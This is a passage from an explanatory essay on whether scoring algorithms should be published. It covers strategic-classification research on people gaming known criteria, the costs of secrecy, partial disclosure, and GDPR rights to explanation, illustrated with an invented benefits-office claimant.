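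Chalkbeat's *Eight years ago, the L.A. Times published teachers’ ratings* (2018) attributes the disagreement to the studies' different methods and quotes the economist Jonah Rockoff, who considers both credible. The movement of stronger pupils was still the main result in Bergman and Hill's final version, *The effects of making performance information public* (2018), but they no longer had clear evidence that teachers improved. They also found a one-year jump in the number of teachers leaving, which their earlier paper had been unable to detect and Pope did not find.

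If low-rated teachers did improve, they reacted to a bad score in the opposite way to Bauer and Gill's borrowers. The setting could explain the difference, since a borrower played one anonymous round, whereas a teacher had to face the same colleagues and parents every day and might get help from the school. Bauer and Gill expected public shame to limit the effect they found. But better test results for pupils don't mean that teachers were better off. Chalkbeat quoted one low-rated teacher who was proud to have put pupils' emotional needs first but felt under pressure to prioritize their own public image in future.

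Teachers in Los Angeles learned their ratings at the same time as everyone else, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the public learning the ratings and how much from teachers learning their own. New York and Virginia later barred the public release of such data. But private ratings can also hurt teachers. Bergman and Hill cite a study by Rockoff and colleagues in which test results rose after principals learned their teachers' ratings, mainly because low-performing teachers lost their jobs. If a rating is wrong, a principal who believes it can do a teacher at least as much harm as a parent who believes it.

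## Does publishing the criteria help people game them?

The Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, uses a formula to choose which tax returns to audit. It keeps the formula and the scores it produces secret because it expects that tax evaders would use them to escape detection. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) collects similar arguments from police forces, credit scoring companies and others.

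People sometimes game criteria they know about. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites two studies. In Colombia, after local officials learned the rule that decided who could join a welfare programme, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In Indonesia, after a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey to look poorer. Nobody had published a rule in Indonesia, but people took the question as a hint that owning a television could count against them.

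### The strategic classification model

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues' *Strategic Classification* (2015) starts from a finding that children do better at school if their parents own many books. A school could use the number of books to choose its pupils, but parents who heard about it could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

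The model is a game with two moves. First, the decision-maker publishes a rule f, which gives each person either 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Then each person, knowing the rule, can change the facts about themselves from x to y, at a cost c(x, y). Their best response is

Δ(x) = the y that gives the highest value of f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance raises a person's payoff from −1 to 1, so they will pay anything below 2 to get it. The decision-maker knows this and chooses the rule that maximises

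Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

where h(x) is the correct decision for the person's original facts. A decision therefore counts as right only if it matches what the person deserved before changing anything. Parents who buy 500 unread books have the same child as before.

The decision-maker can anticipate gaming. Suppose people with a true score of 50 or more are qualified, and the pass mark is 50. To keep the sums simple, passing is worth 1 instead of 2, and each faked point reduces that gain by 0.1, so nobody will fake more than 10 points. Someone with a true score of 45 can fake five points and still come out 0.5 ahead. If people who would only break even also fake points, everyone with a true score of 40 or more can pass.

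The decision-maker can respond by raising the pass mark to 60. A person with a true score of 49 would then have to fake 11 points, and passing isn't worth that much effort to them, so they give up. For a person at 50, who needs 10 points, faking is just worthwhile. The people who pass are again exactly those with a true score of 50 or more, even though everybody knows the rule.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule of this kind when costs are "separable", meaning that

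c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

Here c₁ depends only on where a person starts and c₂ only on where they end up. Books fit this description because going from 50 to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. For costs in general, the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result, showing that even finding a rule that no small change would improve is intractable in general, under a standard assumption in computer science.

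Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated what spammers would lose by changing their messages, for example by removing a link to harmful software. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and these estimates were partly wrong. But the gaming was simulated, so the test does not show how real spammers would have reacted.

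### What a higher bar costs qualified people

Raising the pass mark to 60 to counter faking restores the decision-maker's accuracy, but it also makes some qualified people fake points. Someone with a true score of 55 used to pass without doing anything. Now they must spend 0.5 to fake the five points they need.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the average cost of this kind the social burden:

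social burden = average, over qualified people, of the lowest cost at which each could pass

If qualified people are spread evenly between 50 and 100, the example works out as follows.

| Pass mark | Who passes, by true score | Mistakes | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 and up | accepts unqualified people from 40 to 50 | 0 |
| 55 | 45 and up | accepts unqualified people from 45 to 50 | 0.025 |
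| 60 | 50 and up | none | 0.1 |
| 65 | 55 and up | rejects qualified people from 50 to 55 | 0.225 |

At a pass mark of 60, a fifth of qualified people need extra points. Getting them has an average cost of 0.5, so the average across all qualified people is 0.1. The measure also includes people who would rather give up than get the extra points, as some do at a pass mark of 65.

Milli and colleagues proved that this trade-off is general. If looking better takes more money or effort and looking worse takes none, any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary one after people respond also puts a greater burden on qualified people. A pass mark of 65 would be worse for everyone than 60, but every mark from 50 to 60 is a defensible compromise. Milli and colleagues argue that earlier research looked only at the two ends of this range. An aid agency choosing whom to help after a disaster might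 prefer a mark in the middle, since the people who most need help may be the least able to raise their scores.

The model also assumes that everyone understands the rule at once and responds perfectly, but in practice the knowledge spreads slowly. Self-published romance authors, for example, used private chat groups to swap tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Milli and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker could start with a low bar and raise it as people learn, which would spare qualified people some of the burden in the meantime.

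### When faking costs some people more

The pass mark of 60 works perfectly only because everyone in the example pays the same price per point. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) drops that assumption. Its motivating example is the SAT, an American college admissions test, where richer families can pay for repeated attempts and for courses that teach test-taking tricks.

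If τ is the true score that makes someone qualified, the right pass mark for a group is

σ = c⁻¹(c(τ) + 1)

The right pass mark for a group is the highest score that a barely qualified member can reach by spending 1. Suppose a barely qualified person starts at 50, and members of group A must spend 0.1 per extra point while members of group B must spend 0.2. The right pass mark is then 60 for group A and 55 for group B. The decision-maker usually has to use one mark for both, because the law seldom allows different rules for different races, for example.

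With a pass mark of 60, group B's qualified members between 50 and 55 fail. At 55, group A's unqualified members between 45 and 50 pass. A mark of 58 produces some of each mistake. If the groups are equally large and their scores evenly spread, the total number of mistakes is the same at every mark from 55 to 60, and only who is affected changes. Hu and colleagues proved that the mistakes always follow this pattern. Any sensible rule wrongly accepts people who can fake easily, wrongly rejects people who can't, or does both.

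Subsidising group B to offset its higher costs can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the mark is 55 and a subsidy halves group B's cost to 0.1 per point, the same as group A's. The decision-maker then raises the mark to 60 and makes no mistakes. In group B, a person with a true score of 52 used to pay 0.6 and now pays 0.8, and a person at 55 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.5. No one new in group B passes, and group A is worse off too. Hu and colleagues proved that such cases exist, and that everyone involved would often prefer that nobody could fake anything.

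A subsidy's effect depends on what it pays for. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) studies subsidies that lower the cost of real improvement but not of faking, when the decision-maker withholds some advice about how to qualify. In that model, large enough subsidies narrow the gap between groups.

Groups can also start with different scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. A lender that raises its cutoff score to protect itself from gaming therefore puts more of the burden on creditworthy black applicants, even if gaining a point is equally hard for everyone. Milli and colleagues had to assume how hard it is to gain a point, so their data can't show how large the extra burden is.

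### The price of transparency

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, measure what openness costs the designer of a system with a simple ratio:

price of transparency = designer's error when the algorithm is public ÷ designer's error when it is secret

A price of 1 means that publishing the criteria does not increase the error, and a price of 1.5 means that it increases the error by 50%.

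Their model differs from the one above because exaggerating costs nothing. Each person simply wants the designer to think somewhat better of them than the truth warrants, like a professor whose reference makes a student sound a little stronger than he is. The designer knows how people exaggerate on average and corrects for it before sorting them into groups. The correction is imperfect, because people exaggerate by different amounts. The price then comes to

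(D + Q(v − D)) ÷ Q(v)

where v is how much people's true quality varies, D is the error that remains after the correction, and Q is the error that comes from treating everyone in a group alike. If quality follows a bell curve and D is 10% of v, a designer who sorts people into two groups faces a price of about 1.2. With eight groups, the price is about 3.8. Much of this difference arises because sorting into eight groups was very accurate to begin with, so the same exaggeration does more damage in proportion. A high price of transparency can therefore mean that a system was excellent and is now merely good.

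The ratio is also calculated on the assumption that people are completely honest while the algorithm is secret. But parents might guess that a school favors homes with books, just as people in Indonesia guessed why a census was asking about televisions. If people already exaggerate under secrecy, publication does less harm than the ratio implies. It also leaves out the burden on qualified people and the "price of opacity", other researchers' term for any extra error that hiding the rule causes.

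### An experiment in Kenya

To measure the damage from gaming, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025) built a smartphone app that recorded how people in Kenya used their phones and paid them according to what it recorded. The app imitated digital lenders, which use phone records to decide whether to offer small loans. These lenders have a growing problem with borrowers who learn which habits raise their credit limits. The experiment had 1,557 participants, according to the 2020 version of the paper.

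The researchers first measured how hard each habit was to change by offering randomly chosen participants money to do things like make more calls in a week or receive more texts. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls. The average length of calls was easier to change than how much their length varied. Participants who called themselves tech-savvy found it easier to change their habits.

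The researchers then used these costs to design rules that expect gaming. In their model, for a single habit,

habit after gaming = natural habit + weight ÷ cost of changing it

If a rule pays 6 shillings per text and the cost is 2, a person sends three extra texts. A standard method chooses the weights that best predict an outcome such as income from people's natural habits. The new method, called strategy-robust, chooses the weights that predict best after everyone has changed their habits in response to the rule. It therefore tends to give less weight to habits that are easy to fake.

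If everyone sent exactly three extra texts, the designer could subtract three from each total and lose no information. Gaming does damage because people do it to different degrees, so a high total could belong to a rich person or to a poorer one who is good at gaming. The same problem causes the unavoidable mistakes in Hu and colleagues' model and the imperfect correction in Akyol and colleagues' model.

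In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if it guessed from their phone use that, for example, they had a high income or were intelligent. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the rule. The average weekly payout was about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya, which one study put at $4.80.

| | Fall in performance when people knew the rule | Standard error |
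|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 23% | 5.9 points |
| Strategy-robust rules | 9.3% | 4.2 points |

Strategy-robust rules, which are designed to account for gaming, reduced the loss from transparency by 59%. The standard error is 18.7 percentage points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of the loss. The 2020 version estimated the loss under strategy-robust rules at about 8%. Across a variety of targets, these rules also predicted more accurately than standard ones once people had a reason to game them.

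These are the most useful numbers available on the question because they come from people responding to real money. They show that publishing a rule can do noticeable damage without making it worthless, and that a designer who expects gaming can avoid much of the damage. But the researchers had to run separate experiments to learn how hard each habit was to change, and a benefits office could hardly pay claimants to miss appointments or move house to find that out.

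The experiment's conditions also favored gaming. Sending more texts doesn't make anyone richer, the app openly paid people to imitate someone else, and nobody got into trouble for it. But the rewards were small, and people might try much harder to keep a benefit they live on.

### What makes a rule possible to game

Cofone and Strandburg argue that few scoring systems are this easy to game. In their view, publishing part of a system leads to harmful gaming only if all of the following are true:

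1. People can change the facts that the system measures.
2. The change costs them less than the better decision is worth.
3. They can change enough facts together to alter the result.
4. Publication tells them something useful that they couldn't have guessed.
5. The change doesn't make them more deserving, or correct a mistake the system would have made.

A short applicant for a job stacking shelves can't become taller after learning that the employer prefers tall people. A drug smuggler can change how he buys plane tickets, but may not want to. If police look out for tickets bought with cash at the last minute, he could book two weeks ahead with a credit card, but that would leave a trail and might not suit his business. Most people couldn't have worked out how to game Rotterdam's model, because it combined 315 facts through 500 decision trees. Even someone who had read all the trees would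 have struggled to tell which facts to change together.

The fifth condition differs most from the mathematical models, most of which treat every change as fakery. A borrower who learns that lenders value prompt payment and starts paying on time has become a better borrower. An employer that picks software engineers based on which computer magazines they subscribe to invites gaming. If it announces that it will use their grades in software engineering courses instead, some applicants will study harder. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that organisations can often deal with gaming by finding better criteria instead of hiding bad ones.

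Cofone and Strandburg also distinguish the parts of a system that help people game it from the parts that don't. Knowing what a system is designed to predict helps a cheat very little. A claimant who learns that the benefits office predicts findings of fraud, rather than fraud itself, still doesn't know what to change. They therefore think organisations should generally publish this part of the objective. They add that publishing a list of criteria without the weights is often safe too, an idea they developed further in their 2026 disclosure scheme.

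This legal argument is built on examples, and the evidence only partly supports it. The Kenyan app met all five conditions, and its standard rules did lose accuracy. Cofone and Strandburg also expect people to falsify records only rarely, because organisations can get their data from third parties. But the manipulation in Colombia suggests that officials may also have a reason to game a rule, and they are much closer to the records than the people being judged.

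### How checking changes the answer

Whether a fact is cheap to fake also depends on whether anyone checks it. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add this to the model with a simple price:

price of faking = cost of the fake + chance of getting caught × what the person loses if caught

In their example, a rejected applicant can give up 0.6 to earn a real credential, 0.3 to inflate her income or 0.2 to overstate her savings. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught is worth −1, so a fake that is caught leaves her 2 worse off than one that succeeds. If the lender catches 5% of fakes, overstating her savings has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, which is less than the 0.6 for the credential, so she overstates them. If the lender catches 40%, the expected loss rises to 1.0, and she earns the credential instead. The published criteria,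 her character and what she gives up for each option are the same in both cases.

Some checks wrongly accuse honest people. In the model, the best level of checking is the lowest that makes faking not worthwhile, since more checking only adds false accusations. A decision-maker that doesn't bear the harm of those accusations will prefer fewer checks and more severe penalties than a planner who cares about everyone would.

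### What Anna could do about her score

The benefits office's table has only three entries, each giving a different result, so a claimant who reads it can easily see what to change.

| Entry | How a claimant could avoid the points | What changes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Missed appointment, 2 each | turn up | the claimant attends more reliably, but is no more or less honest about money |
| Recent move, 5 | leave the old address on file | nothing, and the record is now false |
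| Addiction treatment, 8 | don't get treated | the claimant's health suffers |

The second row is ordinary gaming, which the office could discourage by comparing addresses with another register. The first row is harmless for most claimants, though a real cheat who never misses an appointment becomes slightly harder to find.

The third is worse than gaming. If Anna had read the table before she started treatment, she could have seen that treatment would raise her score from 7 to 15, and that without it she would stay below the threshold of 10. Cofone and Strandburg give drug addiction as an example of a fact that people are unlikely to game, because it is so hard to change. But the office's table counts treatment, which anyone can avoid without money or skill while remaining addicted.

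Cofone and Strandburg's fifth condition doesn't catch this problem either. Anna is honest, so flagging her would be a mistake. If she avoids treatment and the office clears her, it makes the right decision, and their test would count her response as correcting a mistake. An audit of the office's errors would show one fewer wrong flag. The harm is to Anna's health, which neither the office's accuracy nor the price of transparency measures. The social burden would include it in principle, but only if someone counted untreated illness as a cost of being cleared.

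More checking wouldn't help, because Anna's file would contain nothing false. It could even make things worse. With treatment on file, Anna could still get down to 8 points by keeping her appointment and hiding her move. If the office starts verifying addresses, she can't hide the move, and avoiding treatment becomes the only way to stay below 10. Publishing the criteria without the weights would be no safer, since a claimant only needs to know that treatment counts against her, and she might assume it counts for more than 8 points.

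Anna is an invented case, and nobody knows how many real claimants would put off treatment for this reason. Some would never read the table, and others would value their health more than a lower risk of investigation. Secrecy would protect them only until someone found out what the office was counting, and claimants who were investigated after treatment might well guess. Taking treatment out of the table would remove the incentive to put it off, and would also stop neighbours from deducing that a claimant had been treated.

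## When does secrecy make the decisions worse?

A secret rule prevents gaming only if people don't try to guess it, and people with money at stake usually do. American credit-scoring companies hide their formulas, yet plenty of websites offer advice on raising a credit score. In Germany, people donated their own records to a project that tried to reconstruct the secret SCHUFA credit-scoring formula. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) use these examples to ask what happens when a decision-maker prepares for gaming but also hides its rule.

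In the pass-mark example, people with a true score of 50 or more are qualified. A person gains 1 by passing and loses 0.1 for each point they fake. A public pass mark of 60 leads to no mistakes.

Now suppose the decision-maker secretly raises the mark to 60 while applicants still believe it is 50. An applicant with a true score of 55 thinks she has already passed, so she does nothing and fails. So does everyone else from 50 up to 60, a group that makes up a fifth of qualified people if their scores are spread evenly between 50 and 100. A person at 45 spends 0.5 to fake five points, reaches 50, and also fails.

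The rule and the applicants are the same as before, so the mistakes come entirely from a false belief about the mark. Even if applicants think the mark is 59, just one point too low, nobody with a true score below 60 fakes enough points to reach 60, and the decision-maker still rejects a fifth of qualified people. Guessing too high does less damage. If applicants think the mark is 63, the only qualified people who give up are the 6% with true scores below 53, though many of the others fake more points than they need.

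### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues measure this damage as a difference between two error rates:

price of opacity = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(Δ_f̂(x))] − Pr[h(x) ≠ f(Δ_f(x))]

Here f is the real rule and f̂ is the rule people believe is in use. As before, h(x) is the correct decision and Δ is a person's best response, to either f̂ or f. If applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the error in the example is 10% when the mark is secret and zero when it is public, so the price of opacity is 0.10.

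The price is certain to be positive if secrecy changes enough results. Let E be the people who would get a different decision under secrecy than under publication. Then

price of opacity > 0 if Pr(E) > 2 × error of the published rule

Suppose a published rule is wrong about 4% of people, and hiding it changes the decision for 10%. At most 4% of people can go from a wrong decision to a right one, so at least 6% must go from right to wrong. The error rate therefore rises by at least two percentage points.

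Ghalme and colleagues also proved that, in their model, everyone in E would pass under the published rule and fail under the secret one. Secrecy therefore keeps out some unqualified people who would have gamed their way in, but also qualified people who didn't know what to do to pass. If it keeps out more unqualified people than qualified ones, it makes the decisions more accurate. The paper includes a simulated population where this happens.

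An organisation that knew what people believed about its pass mark could avoid the problem. If everyone thought the mark was 50, the organisation could secretly set it slightly higher. People who had faked a score of exactly 50 would fail, and almost every qualified person would pass without faking. But an organisation that hides its rule seldom knows what people have guessed, so it usually cannot predict how they will respond.

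### Simulated applicants and real loan data

In their first experiment, Ghalme and colleagues drew 5,000 scores from a bell curve and counted everyone above the average as qualified. Each simulated applicant guessed the rule from a number of past cases and their outcomes. With only a few cases, secrecy added about 50 percentage points to the error, a "price of opacity" of about 0.5. This fell to about 0.3 at around 100 cases and then stopped falling, although the applicants' guesses were nearly perfect by then. Applicants who guess even slightly too low stop just short of the real mark, as they would if they believed it was 59 when it was 60.

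The second experiment used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American website where people lend to each other. The simulated borrowers could change six facts, including how much they asked for and how much of their credit card limit they used. Secrecy added about nine percentage points to the error when borrowers had seen few past cases, and about four when they had seen 4,096. When borrowers had seen few cases, about half of the creditworthy ones who would have passed under a published rule failed under the secret one.

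The loan requests were real, but the borrowers' responses were simulated, and the correct answer for each borrower was Prosper's own credit grade rather than whether they repaid. By contrast, secrecy helped in the Kenyan phone experiment, which used real people. Even the rules designed to withstand gaming did worse when participants knew them. Secrecy may have helped because participants had little time to work out a hidden rule, whereas borrowers can share tips for years.

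### Who finds out about a secret rule

Some people learn more about a hidden rule than others. Suppose the secret pass mark is 60 and two applicants both have a true score of 55. One learns the mark from a cousin who recently passed, so she fakes five points and gets in. The other has heard that the mark is 50, does nothing and fails. They are equally qualified and would find it equally hard to fake each point, so the gap between them comes from what they knew, and publishing the mark would close it. Hu and colleagues studied a gap with a different cause, where faking was harder for some groups.

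*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) studies this inequality between groups. The decision-maker hides its scoring rule, and people infer what they can from the facts and scores of others, perhaps only those similar to themselves. Groups therefore form different beliefs about the same rule and can end up with unequal results. The paper is mainly about whether people put effort into real improvement, so in its setting a poorly informed group can lose the chance to become better qualified, as well as the chance to game the rule.

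Ghalme and colleagues found similar differences when they used the real social network among Prosper's users. They assumed that each person could see the details and loan decisions of their contacts and their contacts' contacts. One well-connected woman worked out that she would get a loan and changed nothing. Another would also have got a loan without changing anything, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, with only one exception. She guessed the rule so badly that she changed her details and lost the loan. A third could have qualified by making worthwhile changes, but from the little she could see, she concluded that the changes needed would outweigh the benefit of the loan.

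A benefits office with a secret points table would probably create the same kind of inequality. A claimant whose friends had been investigated could guess what the office was looking for, while a newcomer to the city could not.

### Rules that keep changing

Many organisations revise their rules as they discover mistakes, so even a person who knows last year's rule may be wrong about this year's. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model a decision-maker that judges one person at a time and can change its rule after each. People know all the past rules but not the current one, much as college applicants may know previous years' cutoff scores. They respond to a weighted average:

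believed rule = (last rule + γ × the one before + γ² × the one before that + …) ÷ (1 + γ + γ² + …)

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how slowly people forget. If γ is close to 0, they consider only the latest rule, and if it is close to 1, they give nearly equal weight to every rule so far.

Hiding the current rule can multiply the bound on mistakes by 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9. For example, a college might reward essays for many years and then switch to an exam. Applicants have time to prepare for only one, and they choose whichever has more weight in their average. If γ is 0.9, the exam has 10% of the weight after one applicant, 19% after two, and more than half only after seven. The first seven applicants therefore prepare for the wrong thing, and the college may reject qualified people even though its new rule is correct.

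In other circumstances, the factor is the largest number of profiles that people can make look the same. When a rule is public, someone who can't pass has no reason to change anything, so if the decision-maker wrongly rejects her, it sees her true facts and can learn from the mistake. When the rule is secret, someone with a slightly wrong belief about it might change her facts anyway. If 20 kinds of applicant can make themselves look alike, the decision-maker can't tell which kind it has wrongly rejected. Shao and colleagues found a method that keeps the total increase to roughly the product of the two factors. If the decision-maker is choosing among only a few possible rules, a more cautious method can keep the number of mistakes roughly in line with the number of rules.

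These results assume that one of the available rules would judge everybody correctly if people responded to it, and that the decision-maker never chooses at random. They also describe the worst possible order of arrivals, so the factor of 10 doesn't predict what an ordinary lender would see. The harm comes from changing the rule, because when a rule stays the same, the average of past rules soon matches it. The French benefits fund kept each version of its score for at least four years, so this lag would matter little there, even if claimants had known the earlier versions.

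People may also learn in a less orderly way, occasionally trying an option that has worked less well in the past, as many standard learning methods do. The decision-maker's mistakes can then keep growing without limit, even when it has only two rules to choose from.

### Rules chosen by lottery

A decision-maker could make its rule harder to predict by drawing it at random for each person. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, proved that the decision-maker can do better by revealing the result of the draw before people act than by keeping it secret until afterward.

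They compared two versions of the lottery. In one, people know only the probability of each rule and must respond before the draw. In the other, the decision-maker draws a rule and shows it to the person, who then responds. If people respond before the draw, there are cases where the decision-maker makes at least Δ ÷ 4 times as many mistakes as the best single rule would, where Δ is the largest number of other profiles that any one profile can turn into. If Δ is 20, that is five times as many. If people see the drawn rule first, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best single rule grows no faster than

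T^(2/3) × (ln N)^(1/3)

where T is the number of people and N is the number of rules to choose from. With 20 rules, and ignoring a constant factor, this comes to about 144 extra mistakes among 1,000 people, or 14%. Among a million people it is about 14,400, or 1.4%.

In the model, the decision-maker has to deal with both an imagined opponent, who chooses which people arrive and tries to cause as many mistakes as possible, and the people themselves, who only want to pass. The opponent chooses before the draw and so can't plan around its result. Showing people the rule makes their behaviour predictable, which helps the decision-maker more than it hurts.

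In the method that achieves this result, the decision-maker announces at random moments that it will accept the next person whatever their facts are. That person has no reason to change anything, so the decision-maker sees their true facts and can work out how each of its rules would have judged them. This wouldn't work in secret, because people who didn't know they would be accepted would still try to change their facts. With 20 rules and a million people, the method accepts about 14,400 people this way. A lender might tolerate that, but a hospital handing out scarce treatments could not.

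### Telling people part of the rule

An organisation can also publish partial information about its rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the decision-maker releases a set of possible rules, which must include the real one. A technology firm might tell applicants that its interview will cover two topics, or a lender might say that it doesn't consider collateral. Applicants all start with the same beliefs about how likely each rule is. They drop the rules that the announcement excludes, scale up the probabilities of the rest, and change facts about themselves if the better chance of passing is worth the effort or expense.

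In one of the paper's examples, rescaled so that each point costs 0.1, half the applicants are unqualified, with a true score of 0, and half are qualified, with a true score of 4. The pass mark is 5. Before any announcement, applicants think the pass mark has a 20% chance of being 1, a 10% chance of being 5 and a 70% chance of being 7.

| What the decision-maker says | Unqualified applicant at 0 | Qualified applicant at 4 |
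|---|---|---|
| The pass mark is 5 | fakes 5 points and passes | fakes 1 point and passes |
| Nothing | fakes 7 points and passes | fakes 3 points and passes |
| The pass mark is 1 or 5 | fakes 1 point and fails | fakes 1 point and passes |

After the partial announcement, applicants think there is a two-thirds chance that the mark is 1. The unqualified applicant can get a two-thirds chance of passing by spending 0.1 to reach 1. Going on to 5 would cost another 0.4 but add only one-third to her chance of passing, so she stops at 1. The qualified applicant is already above 1 and needs just one more point to be certain of passing. Both have the same information, but only the qualified applicant finds it worthwhile to go to 5. Every decision is therefore correct, whereas half are wrong under either full release or silence.

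Saying nothing can also lead to more accurate decisions than full release. In another of the paper's examples, unqualified people can fake scores high enough to clear any available pass mark. Publishing the best mark gives 55% accuracy, while saying nothing gives 100%, because people's existing beliefs happen to be wrong in a way that helps.

For decisions based on a single score, Cohen and colleagues proved that full release wrongly rejects the fewest qualified people, and that silence never wrongly accepts more unqualified people than full release does. Both results hold whatever people believe at first, as long as the pass mark is no lower than the score that makes someone qualified. The choice therefore depends partly on which mistake is worse. If the same holds for fraud scores, a benefits office has a reason to publish if it most wants to avoid investigating honest claimants, and a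 reason to say nothing if it most wants to avoid clearing cheats.

Finding the best partial release is difficult because there are so many to choose from. If people consider 50 rules possible, more than 500 trillion sets include the real one. Adding a false rule to the set makes people less confident about the real one, and the decision-maker may need their confidence to reach an exact level. It would then have to choose false rules whose probabilities add up to an exact total, which is a well-known hard problem in computer science. Cohen and colleagues showed that finding the best release is NP-hard in general, but that a fast method exists if people think all the rules are equally likely. In practice, the decision-maker would also have to know what people believed before the announcement, and it usually doesn't.

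Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, avoid this requirement by assuming that people are cautious and change their facts only if doing so guarantees that they pass under every rule in the published set. A regulator limits how vague the set can be. More vagueness isn't always better for the organisation, because it discourages qualified people as well as unqualified ones. In the pass-mark example, an organisation could use a real mark of 50 and announce only that it lies between 50 and 60. Cautious applicants would aim for 60, so the decisions and the applicants' effort would be the same as if it had published a mark of 60. Vagueness about the weights can do more, and in one of the paper's examples it allows a simple rule to sort people more accurately than any simple rule could if nobody gamed it.

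### Costs that the models leave out

The price of opacity measures wrong decisions, as do the results on changing rules, lotteries and partial release. Hikri and Rosenfeld also consider the social burden. None of these models includes harm from exposure or stigma.

Suppose that publishing the benefits office's points table would spare one honest claimant in 100 a wrong flag without letting any more cheats through. The office should publish if accuracy is the only measure. That would hold even if the table also let Anna's neighbour work out that she had been treated for addiction, or led landlords to distrust everyone who had been, because the models don't include these harms. Announcing only that "health history" counts might hide the 8 points from the neighbour, but it could cast suspicion on far more people, which the models also leave out.

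## Who has a legal right to see what?

In most models of strategic classification, the decision-maker is free to choose how much to publish. In practice, the law partly limits that choice, and it often gives different access to the person judged, the public, and authorities and courts. In the European Union, the main laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data of every kind, and the AI Act, which sets stricter duties for AI systems in sensitive areas. The United States has no national law as broad as either, so people's rights there depend on the kind of decision and where they live.

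### What a person can ask for under the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. If it made an automated decision about them, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide this information about automated decisions without being asked.

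Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can insist on human involvement, give their view and contest the decision.

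Lawyers disagreed for years about whether "meaningful information" included the reasons for a particular decision. As Metikoš (2023) recounts in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note, some scholars thought organisations only had to describe in general terms how the algorithm worked. Others replied that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain, and the firm challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets. It had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic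 facts equal weight.

In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough. The firm disclosed nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the firm had already complied. CK sued again. The Vienna administrative court noticed that the information the firm had given her, including the score, suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

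The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that CK needed to see her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different facts got the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

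The CJEU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of how the firm had actually used her data to reach its result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which of her data the firm used. The firm must provide this even if its system is complicated, but neither a formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would meet that standard. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. They also held that the firm had to explain any difference between the score it had shown CK and the one behind the refusal.

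If this right applied to the invented benefits office, the office could tell Anna in a letter that it had counted her missed appointment, her move and her addiction treatment. It could add that she would have passed without the treatment, and that correcting her address would not have been enough. She would then know which entry mattered without seeing the points table. Such a letter is a counterfactual explanation, so claimants who pooled their letters could still reconstruct much of the rule.

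### Drivers' ratings and passengers' privacy

An explanation may also contain information about somebody else. This problem arose when drivers in the United Kingdom took the taxi platforms Uber and Ola to court in Amsterdam to obtain data that included the ratings passengers had given them. A rating is information about the driver, but it also records a passenger's opinion, and a driver who knows which trip it came from may be able to identify the passenger.

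In 2021 the district court ordered Uber to provide the ratings in a form drivers could not trace to particular passengers, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the case. The court refused the drivers' other requests, which included reports based on passengers' feedback and the start and end points of trips. It found each either too vague or an invasion of passengers' privacy. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that Ola also had to provide anonymised ratings, along with the information behind its earnings profiles and fraud probability scores.

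This arrangement shows the driver the rating but hides who gave it. That protects passengers from angry drivers, but a driver who can't tell which trip a bad rating refers to can hardly argue that it was unfair. Removing names also does little to protect a passenger if the driver had only one trip that evening.

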